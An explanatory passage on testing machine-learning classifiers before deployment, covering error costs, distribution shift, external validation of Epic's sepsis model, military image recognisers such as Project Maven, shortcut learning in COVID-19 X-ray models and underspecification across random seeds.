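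### Listing hazards before training

Engineers who design aircraft or chemical plants usually list what could go wrong, whom it would hurt and how badly before they build anything. They then decide what to do about each hazard. A developer can do the same before training a classifier, when it is still easy to add a category, collect different pictures or abandon the project.

The list of costly errors should start from the harmful outcome rather than its cause. Few people in 1983 would have thought of sunlight on high clouds as a cause of false alarms, but anyone could have foreseen that a warning system might report an attack that wasn't happening. Similarly, a team at Google only had to ask which labels would be intolerable on a picture of a person, not predict why its model would confuse people with animals.

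This makes the 999,000 confusions manageable, because the team no longer has to judge how harmful each one would be. It can choose perhaps ten labels and forbid the software to post them unless the probability that the picture shows a person is tiny. Such a rule would have let Google Photos keep labelling gorillas in clear pictures of them. But it relies on the model's ability to recognise a person. If the trouble was a shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training pictures, the estimate could have been wrong for the people the rule was meant to protect. The developers would have to test the rule on pictures of dark-skinned people, whereas Google's complete block avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model.

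A list of possible failures helps only if someone acts on it. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, and the NTSB says Uber anticipated the risk from its software's limitations but did not adequately manage it. A school's list should include the case where a gun is out of the cameras' view. The remedy is another camera or a different kind of protection, because changing the model cannot fix this failure.

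### Asking the people affected, and settling for a range

Developers are more likely to list the right hazards if they ask the people who would suffer from them. A Black colleague or customer could easily have told Google what the label "gorilla" on a portrait would mean. Pupils and parents near Baltimore could have explained what it is like for a teenager to face armed police, and they might have asked who tells the principal when staff cancel an alert.

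Consultation can also miss people whom errors harm. A company can invite its customers to a meeting, but the woman who died in Tempe was not a customer, and according to the NTSB, the local fire department had no home address for her. People who do attend may disagree. A school that asks a hundred families how bad a false alarm would be is likely to get a wide range of answers, and a parent's answer may change after a shooting in the news.

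The board can still compare thresholds across that range, as in the previous section, but the comparison may not settle the choice. Suppose the families' answers imply that one miss is as bad as anywhere from 1,000 to 25,000 false alarms. The invented school's best threshold changes from 0.95 to 0.80 at 8,500, which falls within that range. The board then has to judge whether a miss is worse than 8,500 false alarms.

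An estimated range for the cost of errors covers only the errors that someone thought to consider. Before 2015, a developer asked about the cost of a wrong label in a photo app might have said that users would ignore it or, at worst, complain. That estimate would have been reasonable for nearly all possible mislabelings, but it would have badly understated the harm done in 2015, when Google Photos labeled two Black people as gorillas.

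### Software that allows for unknown costs

Russell proposes that the software should treat the costs of errors as uncertain. It could ask its designers, for example, whether mistaking a dog for a cat is worse than mistaking a person for an animal, and it might refuse to label some pictures when it doesn't know how serious a mistake would be. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes his broader argument that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal and exception for a machine in advance, so a machine should remain uncertain about what people want and look to them for guidance.

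Suppose a photo service's software is 95% sure of a picture's label. Leaving the picture unlabelled costs 0.5, and a wrong label usually costs 1. If the software treats that cost of 1 as certain, posting the label has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so it posts the label. If it instead allows for a 1% chance that this particular mistake would cost 10,000, the average cost of a mistake rises to about 101, and the expected cost of posting the label rises to about 5. That is more than 0.5, so the software leaves the picture unlabelled.

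The software could also ask the designer how much the mistake would cost. There is a 99% chance that the designer will say 1, in which case the software posts the label at an expected cost of 0.05. Otherwise it stays silent at a cost of 0.5. The average is about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for staying silent without asking, so the question is worth asking if it costs less than about 0.45. The designer's answer will also apply to every later picture with the same possible confusion. The software would ask about the most common confusions first, so the designers would never have to assign costs to all 999,000.

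Someone still has to supply the 1% and the 10,000. If the designers had set the worst imaginable cost at 10, the average cost of a mistake would have been 1.09 and the software would have posted the label. The wording of the questions also matters. Russell's sample question about mistaking "a person as an animal" groups gorillas with dogs and seals, so a cautious answer would have prevented the insult to Alciné but also made the software refuse to label many harmless pictures of people with their pets.

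Accounting for uncertainty about costs does not correct a model that gives the right answer far too low a probability. If the software had assigned a one-in-a-million probability that Alciné's photo showed a person, even a cost of 10,000 for mislabeling a person would have added only 0.01 to the expected cost of "gorilla", and the software would still have applied that label.

The proposal also works only when there is time to wait and waiting does no harm. A photo service meets both conditions, since its users can do without a label for a day. Petrov had only minutes, and his superiors were waiting for his answer. Uber's software left the decision to a person, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded no alert for the first second.

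## Checking whether the data resemble the place of use

The cost calculations in the last two sections use a recall and a false-alarm rate that the invented company measured on its own images. If the school's cameras produce different images, both rates may be wrong, and better cost estimates will not correct them. Such a difference between the test data and the data in real use is called distribution shift, and it takes three forms.

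### Three kinds of shift

As before, x is an image and y its label. P(x) describes the mix of images, such as how many are dark or blurred. P(y) is the base rate. P(y | x) is the chance that an image like x should be labeled "gun".

**Input shift** (or covariate shift) changes P(x) but not P(y | x). Suppose the company took most of its pictures in bright halls, and the school has dim corridors. The correct label for a pistol is the same in dim light, but the model may miss it because the training set contained few images like it.

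**Base-rate shift** (or label shift) changes how common each class is, P(y), while gun images and harmless images each look the same as before. Half of the company's images show guns, but only one in 100,000 of the school's images does. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same at the school, but precision falls. Elkan's odds formula corrects the scores for the new base rate.

**Relation shift** (or concept shift) means that the correct label for the same image is different in the place of use. Suppose the company labelled air pistols "no gun", but the school bans them and wants an alarm when one appears. A model that matched the company's labels perfectly would miss every air pistol at the school.

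The data and the place of use often differ in several ways at once. A hospital that buys a model may have older patients and more cases of the disease than the developer's hospitals, and it may define the disease differently.

### Why a random split reveals none of them

The company shuffled its 20,000 images and split them into training, validation and test sets, so each set has roughly the same mix. If 1% of the images show snow, about 20 of the 2,000 test images will too. If no image comes from a camera pointing straight down, the test set has none either, and the test score doesn't measure how well the system works with such cameras.

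The same goes for the other two kinds of shift. Half the images in every set show a gun, because half of the whole collection does. Air pistols go unnoticed, like the holstered pistols earlier, because the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. A close match between validation and test scores shows only that the developers did not overfit the validation set.

A developer can learn more by splitting the data by place or date. If the images come from ten buildings, the developer could train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this for each building. A large drop in performance would show the school that the model does badly in unfamiliar buildings. But if all ten buildings have bright halls, this test can't measure how well the model works in dim ones.

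### Why representative data are hard to get

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, distinguishes sound data from complete data. Data are sound if every example is a legitimate input, and complete if the examples cover all the inputs the system could receive. Complete data are much harder to get, because conditions keep changing and nobody can record an event that has not happened yet. Developers often fill gaps with simulated or altered images, but they first have to find them, a task the report calls "incredibly challenging".

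#### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Some outcomes are recorded only if someone takes a particular action. A bank finds out whether a customer repays a loan only if it lends the money, so its data contain no outcomes for the people it refused. If the invented school's guard looks only at images that set off an alarm, the school will learn about the system's false alarms but not about its misses.

A hypothetical hospital shows how this affects a test. Doctors there recognise and treat 80 of 100 patients who have a hard-to-spot infection. The records list those 80 as cases and the other 20 as healthy. A model flags 60 of the 80 recorded cases and 4 of the 20 patients recorded as healthy.

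| | According to the records | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 100 |
| Cases the model flagged | 60 | 64 |
| Recall | 75% | 64% |

The test also counts the four alerts for untreated patients as false alarms, although the model could have helped those patients most. More records of the same kind would not fix this problem.

#### Labels that stand in for the real aim

Developers sometimes cannot measure what they want to predict, so they train the model on something easier to obtain. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but its model predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

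Sick people generally cost more to treat, so cost seemed a reasonable substitute for illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

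The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a held-out test scored against costs would not have revealed the problem, however many patients it included. The researchers found it by comparing the model's scores with the patients' health.

#### Opponents who hide and adapt

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that an army can't gather more pictures of enemy missile launchers the way a carmaker can send out a car to photograph more pedestrians. The army may have plenty of overhead images of a weapon but almost none from other angles. Secrecy makes pictures scarce, and camouflage makes the few available ones unreliable for predicting how the weapon will look in the next battle.

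Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. An opponent who learns what the software recognises can also change how the targets look, and a good result this month may give them a reason to do so, which would make the result out of date. School pupils could do something similar if they found out that the cameras miss a gun in a certain kind of bag.

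### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

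External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or time that supplied none of its training data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the ROC curve was only 0.63, where guessing would give about 0.5.

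The hospital used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The published totals give this confusion matrix:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Recall was 33% and precision 12%. The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received antibiotics in time, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whom doctors might otherwise have treated late.

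#### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that each hospital should do before using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also called the threshold low, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients but not for ward doctors and nurses. Epic added that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients and that customers can inspect how it works.

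A higher threshold would have cut false alarms. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, cites an Epic report in which precision rises from 16% at a threshold of 4% to 50% at a threshold of 40%. But the model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases at the low threshold, and raising it could only increase the number missed. The threshold also doesn't affect the ROC area, so it cannot explain why Michigan got 0.63 when Epic had reported at least 0.76. Local tuning might have narrowed that gap.

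#### What the developer had counted as sepsis

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, blamed the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

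*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing matters. The researchers scored the same model three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, each time leaving out more of the model's later predictions.

| Predictions counted | ROC area | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
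| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before doctors ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An area of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already suspected an infection. This is the same kind of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan found in the study of high blood pressure. The last row may be a slightly unfair test, because early predictions also have fewer laboratory results to draw on.

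Neither Michigan study separates the effect of different patients from the effect of different labels. But the ROC area fell by 0.25 between the first two rows, although the patients and hospital were the same. That drop is larger than the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, so a buyer who sees such a gap should compare definitions and timing before attributing it to the local population.

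#### Other hospitals

Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals in one network. The study found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, in which case the model would be less useful at hospitals where sepsis is more common.

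In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas. Within a six-hour window, its recall was 14.7% and its precision was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports ROC areas from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The top of that range equals Epic's best figure, so a hospital could have found a published study supporting almost any opinion of the model.

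#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis predictor, which uses a different type of model and which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. The company reported ROC areas of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one to give a recall of 60%.

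| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| ROC area | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model beat the old one at every site, and this time the developer's figures were close to what outsiders found. But one hospital could not have relied on another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best ROC area and the fewest false alarms per patient without sepsis, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

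If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, for whom Epic says the scores are unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

Even this careful study had selectively recorded outcomes. It counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it missed those whose sepsis nobody treated. The model's alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would turn a few false alarms into recorded cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch.

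By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental program that the US Air Force had built to recognise targets. It worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident in its answers.

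This is an input shift, since a missile seen from above is still a missile. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the failure. It also comes from a general's spoken summary, and Defense One doesn't say how many images were tested. The result is best read as an example of how badly a recogniser can fail, not as an estimate of typical performance.

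The misplaced confidence is the more worrying result for a buyer. A model's scores are calibrated, if at all, for images like those its developers used. On other images, a high score may not indicate whether the model is right. The previous sections described a system that passes doubtful cases to a person. If this program's scores stayed near 90%, such a system would have sent hardly any of its cases to a person. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

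### Maven: 60% on average, half that in snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses image recognition to find military equipment in satellite and drone images. Livingstone puts its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and says it falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

She wrote that in March 2026, in an article about the US strike on a school in Minab. But the figures come from a Bloomberg story that was out by 29 February 2024, when it appeared in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), so they describe the software as it was then or earlier. According to the news site Nordot, Bloomberg reported that the task was to identify a tank and that the worst results came in snow.

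*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, says Maven's software had difficulty with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. One explanation is that the training data emphasised deserts, as *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and few armies will have that many pictures of wrecked tanks in snow before a war starts.

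The 60% also depends on the mix of test images. If a fifth of them showed snow and the software got 30% of those right, it must have got 67.5% of the rest right:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 67.5% = 60%

With these invented shares, a unit in the desert would do better than the headline figure and a unit in a northern winter would do half as well. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Livingstone gives no separate figure for analysts working in the same bad conditions.

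Military exercises have the same limitation. In the 2020 exercise that OODA Loop describes, Maven picked out a decommissioned tank in North Carolina and soldiers confirmed the choice. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* explains that the Army used such live-fire exercises as operational tests. These exercises can show whether the whole process works, from taking the picture to firing the rocket, but practice targets on a home range don't show how well Maven can find camouflaged vehicles in Ukraine.

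The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official measures the year's progress by speed, saying delays fell 80%. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also begun to accredit its models against formal criteria. These more recent public statements are compatible with a large improvement since 2024, but an outsider cannot tell from them how large any improvement is or whether it extends to snow.

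According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the first Maven algorithm reached about 80% a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East. It had to find people, vehicles and buildings in video from one type of drone. Such percentages mean little without their conditions, so the later figure of 60% doesn't show that Maven got worse.

### How to check before buying

#### Write down the conditions of use

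Makers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a car may drive itself, and call this the operational design domain. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a statement about performance should always include the conditions under which it was measured. Without those conditions, statements such as "the car is safe" and "the model has 95% recall" are incomplete.

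The hypothetical school can list its own conditions by walking round the building with the caretaker. The list should include the height and angle of each camera, the light at different hours, winter coats, crowds between lessons and events such as the school play. It should also define what counts as a gun, because a mismatch with the definition used in the test data can be as harmful as poor lighting.

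#### Count the test cases in each condition

The school then asks the company how many test images it has for each condition. The company divides the results of its original test accordingly:

| Condition (invented) | Share of the school's images | Guns found in the test | False alarms in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, camera at a slant | 55% | 882 of 900 (98%) | 5 of 900 (0.6%) |
| Dim corridor, camera at a slant | 40% | 68 of 100 (68%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
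| Camera looking straight down | 5% | 0 images | 0 images |

Nine tenths of the test images came from conditions that make up just over half of the school's images. The empty row matters as much as the poor result above it. The Air Force's program failed on a change of this kind, and a score averaged over all images would not have shown it.

#### Validate the model somewhere new

The next step is an external validation, with the model's weights and threshold fixed. As the sepsis studies show, the buyer should choose the definition of a real case and count only outputs that arrive early enough to be useful. The next section explains how this validation may also reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in the developer's data.

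The false-alarm rate is easy to measure. The school's cameras produce about 28,000 images in a five-day week, nearly all of them harmless. If the software runs for a week while nobody acts on its alarms, staff need to check only the images that triggered an alarm. But the 28,000 images contain far fewer independent cases, and a week in June provides little evidence of how the software will perform when people wear winter coats.

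Recall is harder to measure because the school has almost no images of guns. Staff could carry replicas past the cameras after hours, having warned the police. This would test the system with the school's own cameras and lighting, including the cameras that point straight down. But a teacher holding a replica may behave differently from an attacker, so staged footage is better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out.

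Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, after the 2021 Michigan study, an editorial in the same journal urged health systems to employ data scientists who can evaluate models locally. Few schools could afford a data scientist, but several could share the cost of one. They would need to compare their cameras first, because the same product can perform very differently at different sites, as the second version of Epic's model did at the four health systems that tested it.

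#### Reweight the results where possible

If the test set covers a condition but contains too little of it, the school can adjust the average. Each test image gets a weight:

weight = condition's share at the school / condition's share in the test set

An image in good light gets a weight of 0.55 / 0.90 ≈ 0.6, and one from a dim corridor gets 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. Together they contribute 0.55 × 98% + 0.40 × 68%, or about 81%, to the weighted recall. The remaining 5% of images come from cameras looking straight down, and their weight would be 0.05 / 0, which is undefined. The school can therefore only calculate a range for overall recall, from about 81% if the system detects no guns on those cameras to 86% if it detects every one, which is well below the advertised 95%.

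The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate between 2.3% and 7.3%. With a million images a year, that means at least 23,000 false alarms, rather than the 10,000 expected from the company's average.

The recall calculation assumes that a gun is as likely to turn up in one condition as in another. If an attacker would probably come through the well-lit main entrance, the true recall may be higher. The 68% is also uncertain, because Hoeffding's margin for 100 images is 13.6 points. This condition counts for 40% of the total, so that margin alone makes the weighted recall uncertain by more than 5 points either way.

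When nobody can list the relevant conditions, a developer can train a second classifier to tell the company's images from the school's, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier does no better than guessing on held-out images, it has found no difference between the two sets. Otherwise, the developer can weight each company image by q / (1 − q), where q is the classifier's calibrated probability that the image comes from the school. This method doesn't require labels for guns, but it can also pick up harmless differences, such as the date that one brand of camera prints in the corner.

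Reweighting changes how much each existing test example counts. It cannot supply results for a camera angle that the company never photographed, outcomes for patients whom no doctor treated, or pictures of a tank in a disguise that the enemy has not yet used. It also doesn't correct labels. If the company marked every air pistol "no gun", those labels are wrong for the school at any weight, and someone has to relabel the images.

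## Finding failures that an average score conceals

The school in the invented example could reweight the company's results because someone had recorded the light and the camera angle for every test image. A model can also fail because of a feature that nobody recorded, and then even a reweighted average doesn't reveal the failure. Many of the best-documented cases come from X-rays, because a doctor can re-examine the image to check what it shows.

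### COVID-19 models that relied on lettering

In 2020, several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar models from similar data to check whether the models relied on shortcuts rather than signs of disease.

The earlier teams had taken their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and their other X-rays from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, using 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering or the cropping, therefore separated the two classes perfectly. A random split put the same difference into the test set, so the held-out score was high. On X-rays from hospitals around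 Valencia in Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance.

The team checked whether the models' complexity or a difference in how positive cases were defined could explain that drop. Simpler models lost as much performance. So did the original models when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, which rules out the difference in definitions.

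The team then looked for the features the models used. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a score, sometimes picked out the lungs, but often also the edges of the image and the markers that label the body's left or right side. A second program, trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, altered the lungs in medically sensible ways but also added and removed side markers.

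An experiment confirmed that side markers could sway the model. The team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and changed nothing else. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative X-ray's odds by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive one's odds as far. These figures come from one pair of images, so they don't show how often the marker decides a case.

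External validation can miss a shortcut that works on both the training data and the external data. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in the Spanish data too. Models can also recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from a new hospital, so if more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. DeGrave's team concluded that only a minority of its models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

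Careful data collection helps avoid shortcuts but doesn't guarantee their absence. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. The classifiers found differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each classifier can find only the kind of shortcut it was built to detect.

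The invented company could make the same mistake by photographing actors with guns in an empty school during the summer holidays and taking its harmless images in term time. A model could then score well by treating empty corridors as a sign of a gun.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

Teachers of machine learning have long illustrated shortcuts with a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the ones without from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

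The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on Gwern.net, collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no original source for any of them. The versions contradict each other. In an older telling that *Detecting Tanks* reproduces, the tanks were in the sun and the empty woods were under cloud. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed, and others blame the time of day. The essay traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s about an early research project, whose researchers had built their data set to avoid the problem.

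A newer story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, comes from a real experiment, but people misremember it. The researchers trained the classifier badly on purpose, to see whether people would spot the fault. Gwern.net recommends using real examples instead, and the COVID-19 models are a good one.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A hidden subgroup is a group of cases that the labels don't distinguish and on which the model does worse. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found one in the same American collection of 112,120 X-rays. The paper examined a published model that looks for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

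A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible in each test case, and the team scored the model separately on cases with and without one.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | ROC area | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
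| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | |

The model did best on patients whose collapsed lung had already been treated, though a treated collapsed lung is usually harmless and an untreated one can kill. A hospital that saw only the overall score of 0.87 could not have known that the model did worse on the patients who most needed it.

A model can do badly on a subgroup even without a shortcut like the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture model whose area under the ROC curve was 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which doctors are also more likely to miss.

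The invented company's recall of 95% could conceal a similar failure. Suppose that 870 of its 1,000 test images with a gun show the gun held out in front, and the model finds 860 of them, or 99%. In the other 130, someone holds the gun low against a leg, and the model finds only 90, or 69%. Overall, it still finds 950 of the 1,000. But the school most needs an alarm while the gun is still low, before anyone has fired.

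### Fifty models that differ only in the random seed

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the order of the training images. Developers usually treat the seed as a minor detail because models trained with different seeds get almost the same held-out score.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image model, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. Some used the ordinary test images with one property strongly altered. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings.

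| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness altered | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of such models will get between 75.7% and 76.1% on the unaltered images, but between 15% and 24% on the pixelated ones. The correlations between the ordinary score and scores on altered images were too weak to distinguish from zero, so the ordinary score did not predict which models would do best on altered images.

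D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many models can fit the training data and score equally well on the held-out test, and the random seed determines which one the developer gets. In the COVID-19 case, by contrast, using the shortcut improved the score, so any model trained to score as high as possible would tend to use it. With underspecification, one of the equally accurate models may be sound, but the held-out test cannot identify it.

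Seeds mattered more on some test sets than on others. On ObjectNet, the models had similar accuracies, although any two disagreed on about half the images, compared with about a quarter of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. A larger model with far more initial training was much more accurate on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but its standard deviation across seeds was still eight times as large as on unaltered images.

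The team found the same effect in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. It trained ten copies of the model and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' areas under the ROC curve varied more on these images than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with the new camera could therefore need a different threshold for each copy.

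### Does a good score on familiar data carry over?

A serious objection to this worry is that, in most comparisons, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. The rebuilt ImageNet test was an early example. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the pattern much more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*, using more than 3,000 trained models.

"Accuracy on the Line" plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data, using rescaled axes, and fitted a straight line. R², the share of the variation in new-data accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.88 for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for those that had not. If such a line holds, the model with the best held-out score should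 also be the best on new data.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including a set of tissue slides in which models look for breast cancer. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%.

The seed experiment is consistent with the general pattern. A line through weak and strong models shows that a model with 80% accuracy usually beats one with 60%, but it cannot rank 50 models that all score 76%. Buyers tend to compare products with similar advertised scores, so the line often can't help them choose.

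#### The 2025 challenge

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues at MIT asked whether the line still holds for parts of the new data. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any of a set of conditions. The training images came from four collections, and the new data were 71,433 X-rays from a fifth.

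Across all the new X-rays, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new data was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect rising line and −1 a perfect falling one. An algorithm then searched for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation. It found 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on these X-rays.

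An average can hide such a reversal if the better model gains enough on the remaining patients. In this invented example, model A has the higher accuracy at the first hospital, and both models then go to a second one:

| Patients at the second hospital (invented) | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 750 in the subset | 525 (70%) | 540 (72%) |
| 250 others | 240 (96%) | 180 (72%) |
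| All 1,000 | 765 (76.5%) | 720 (72%) |

The hospital would choose A, and on average it would be right, but three quarters of its patients would be slightly better off with B.

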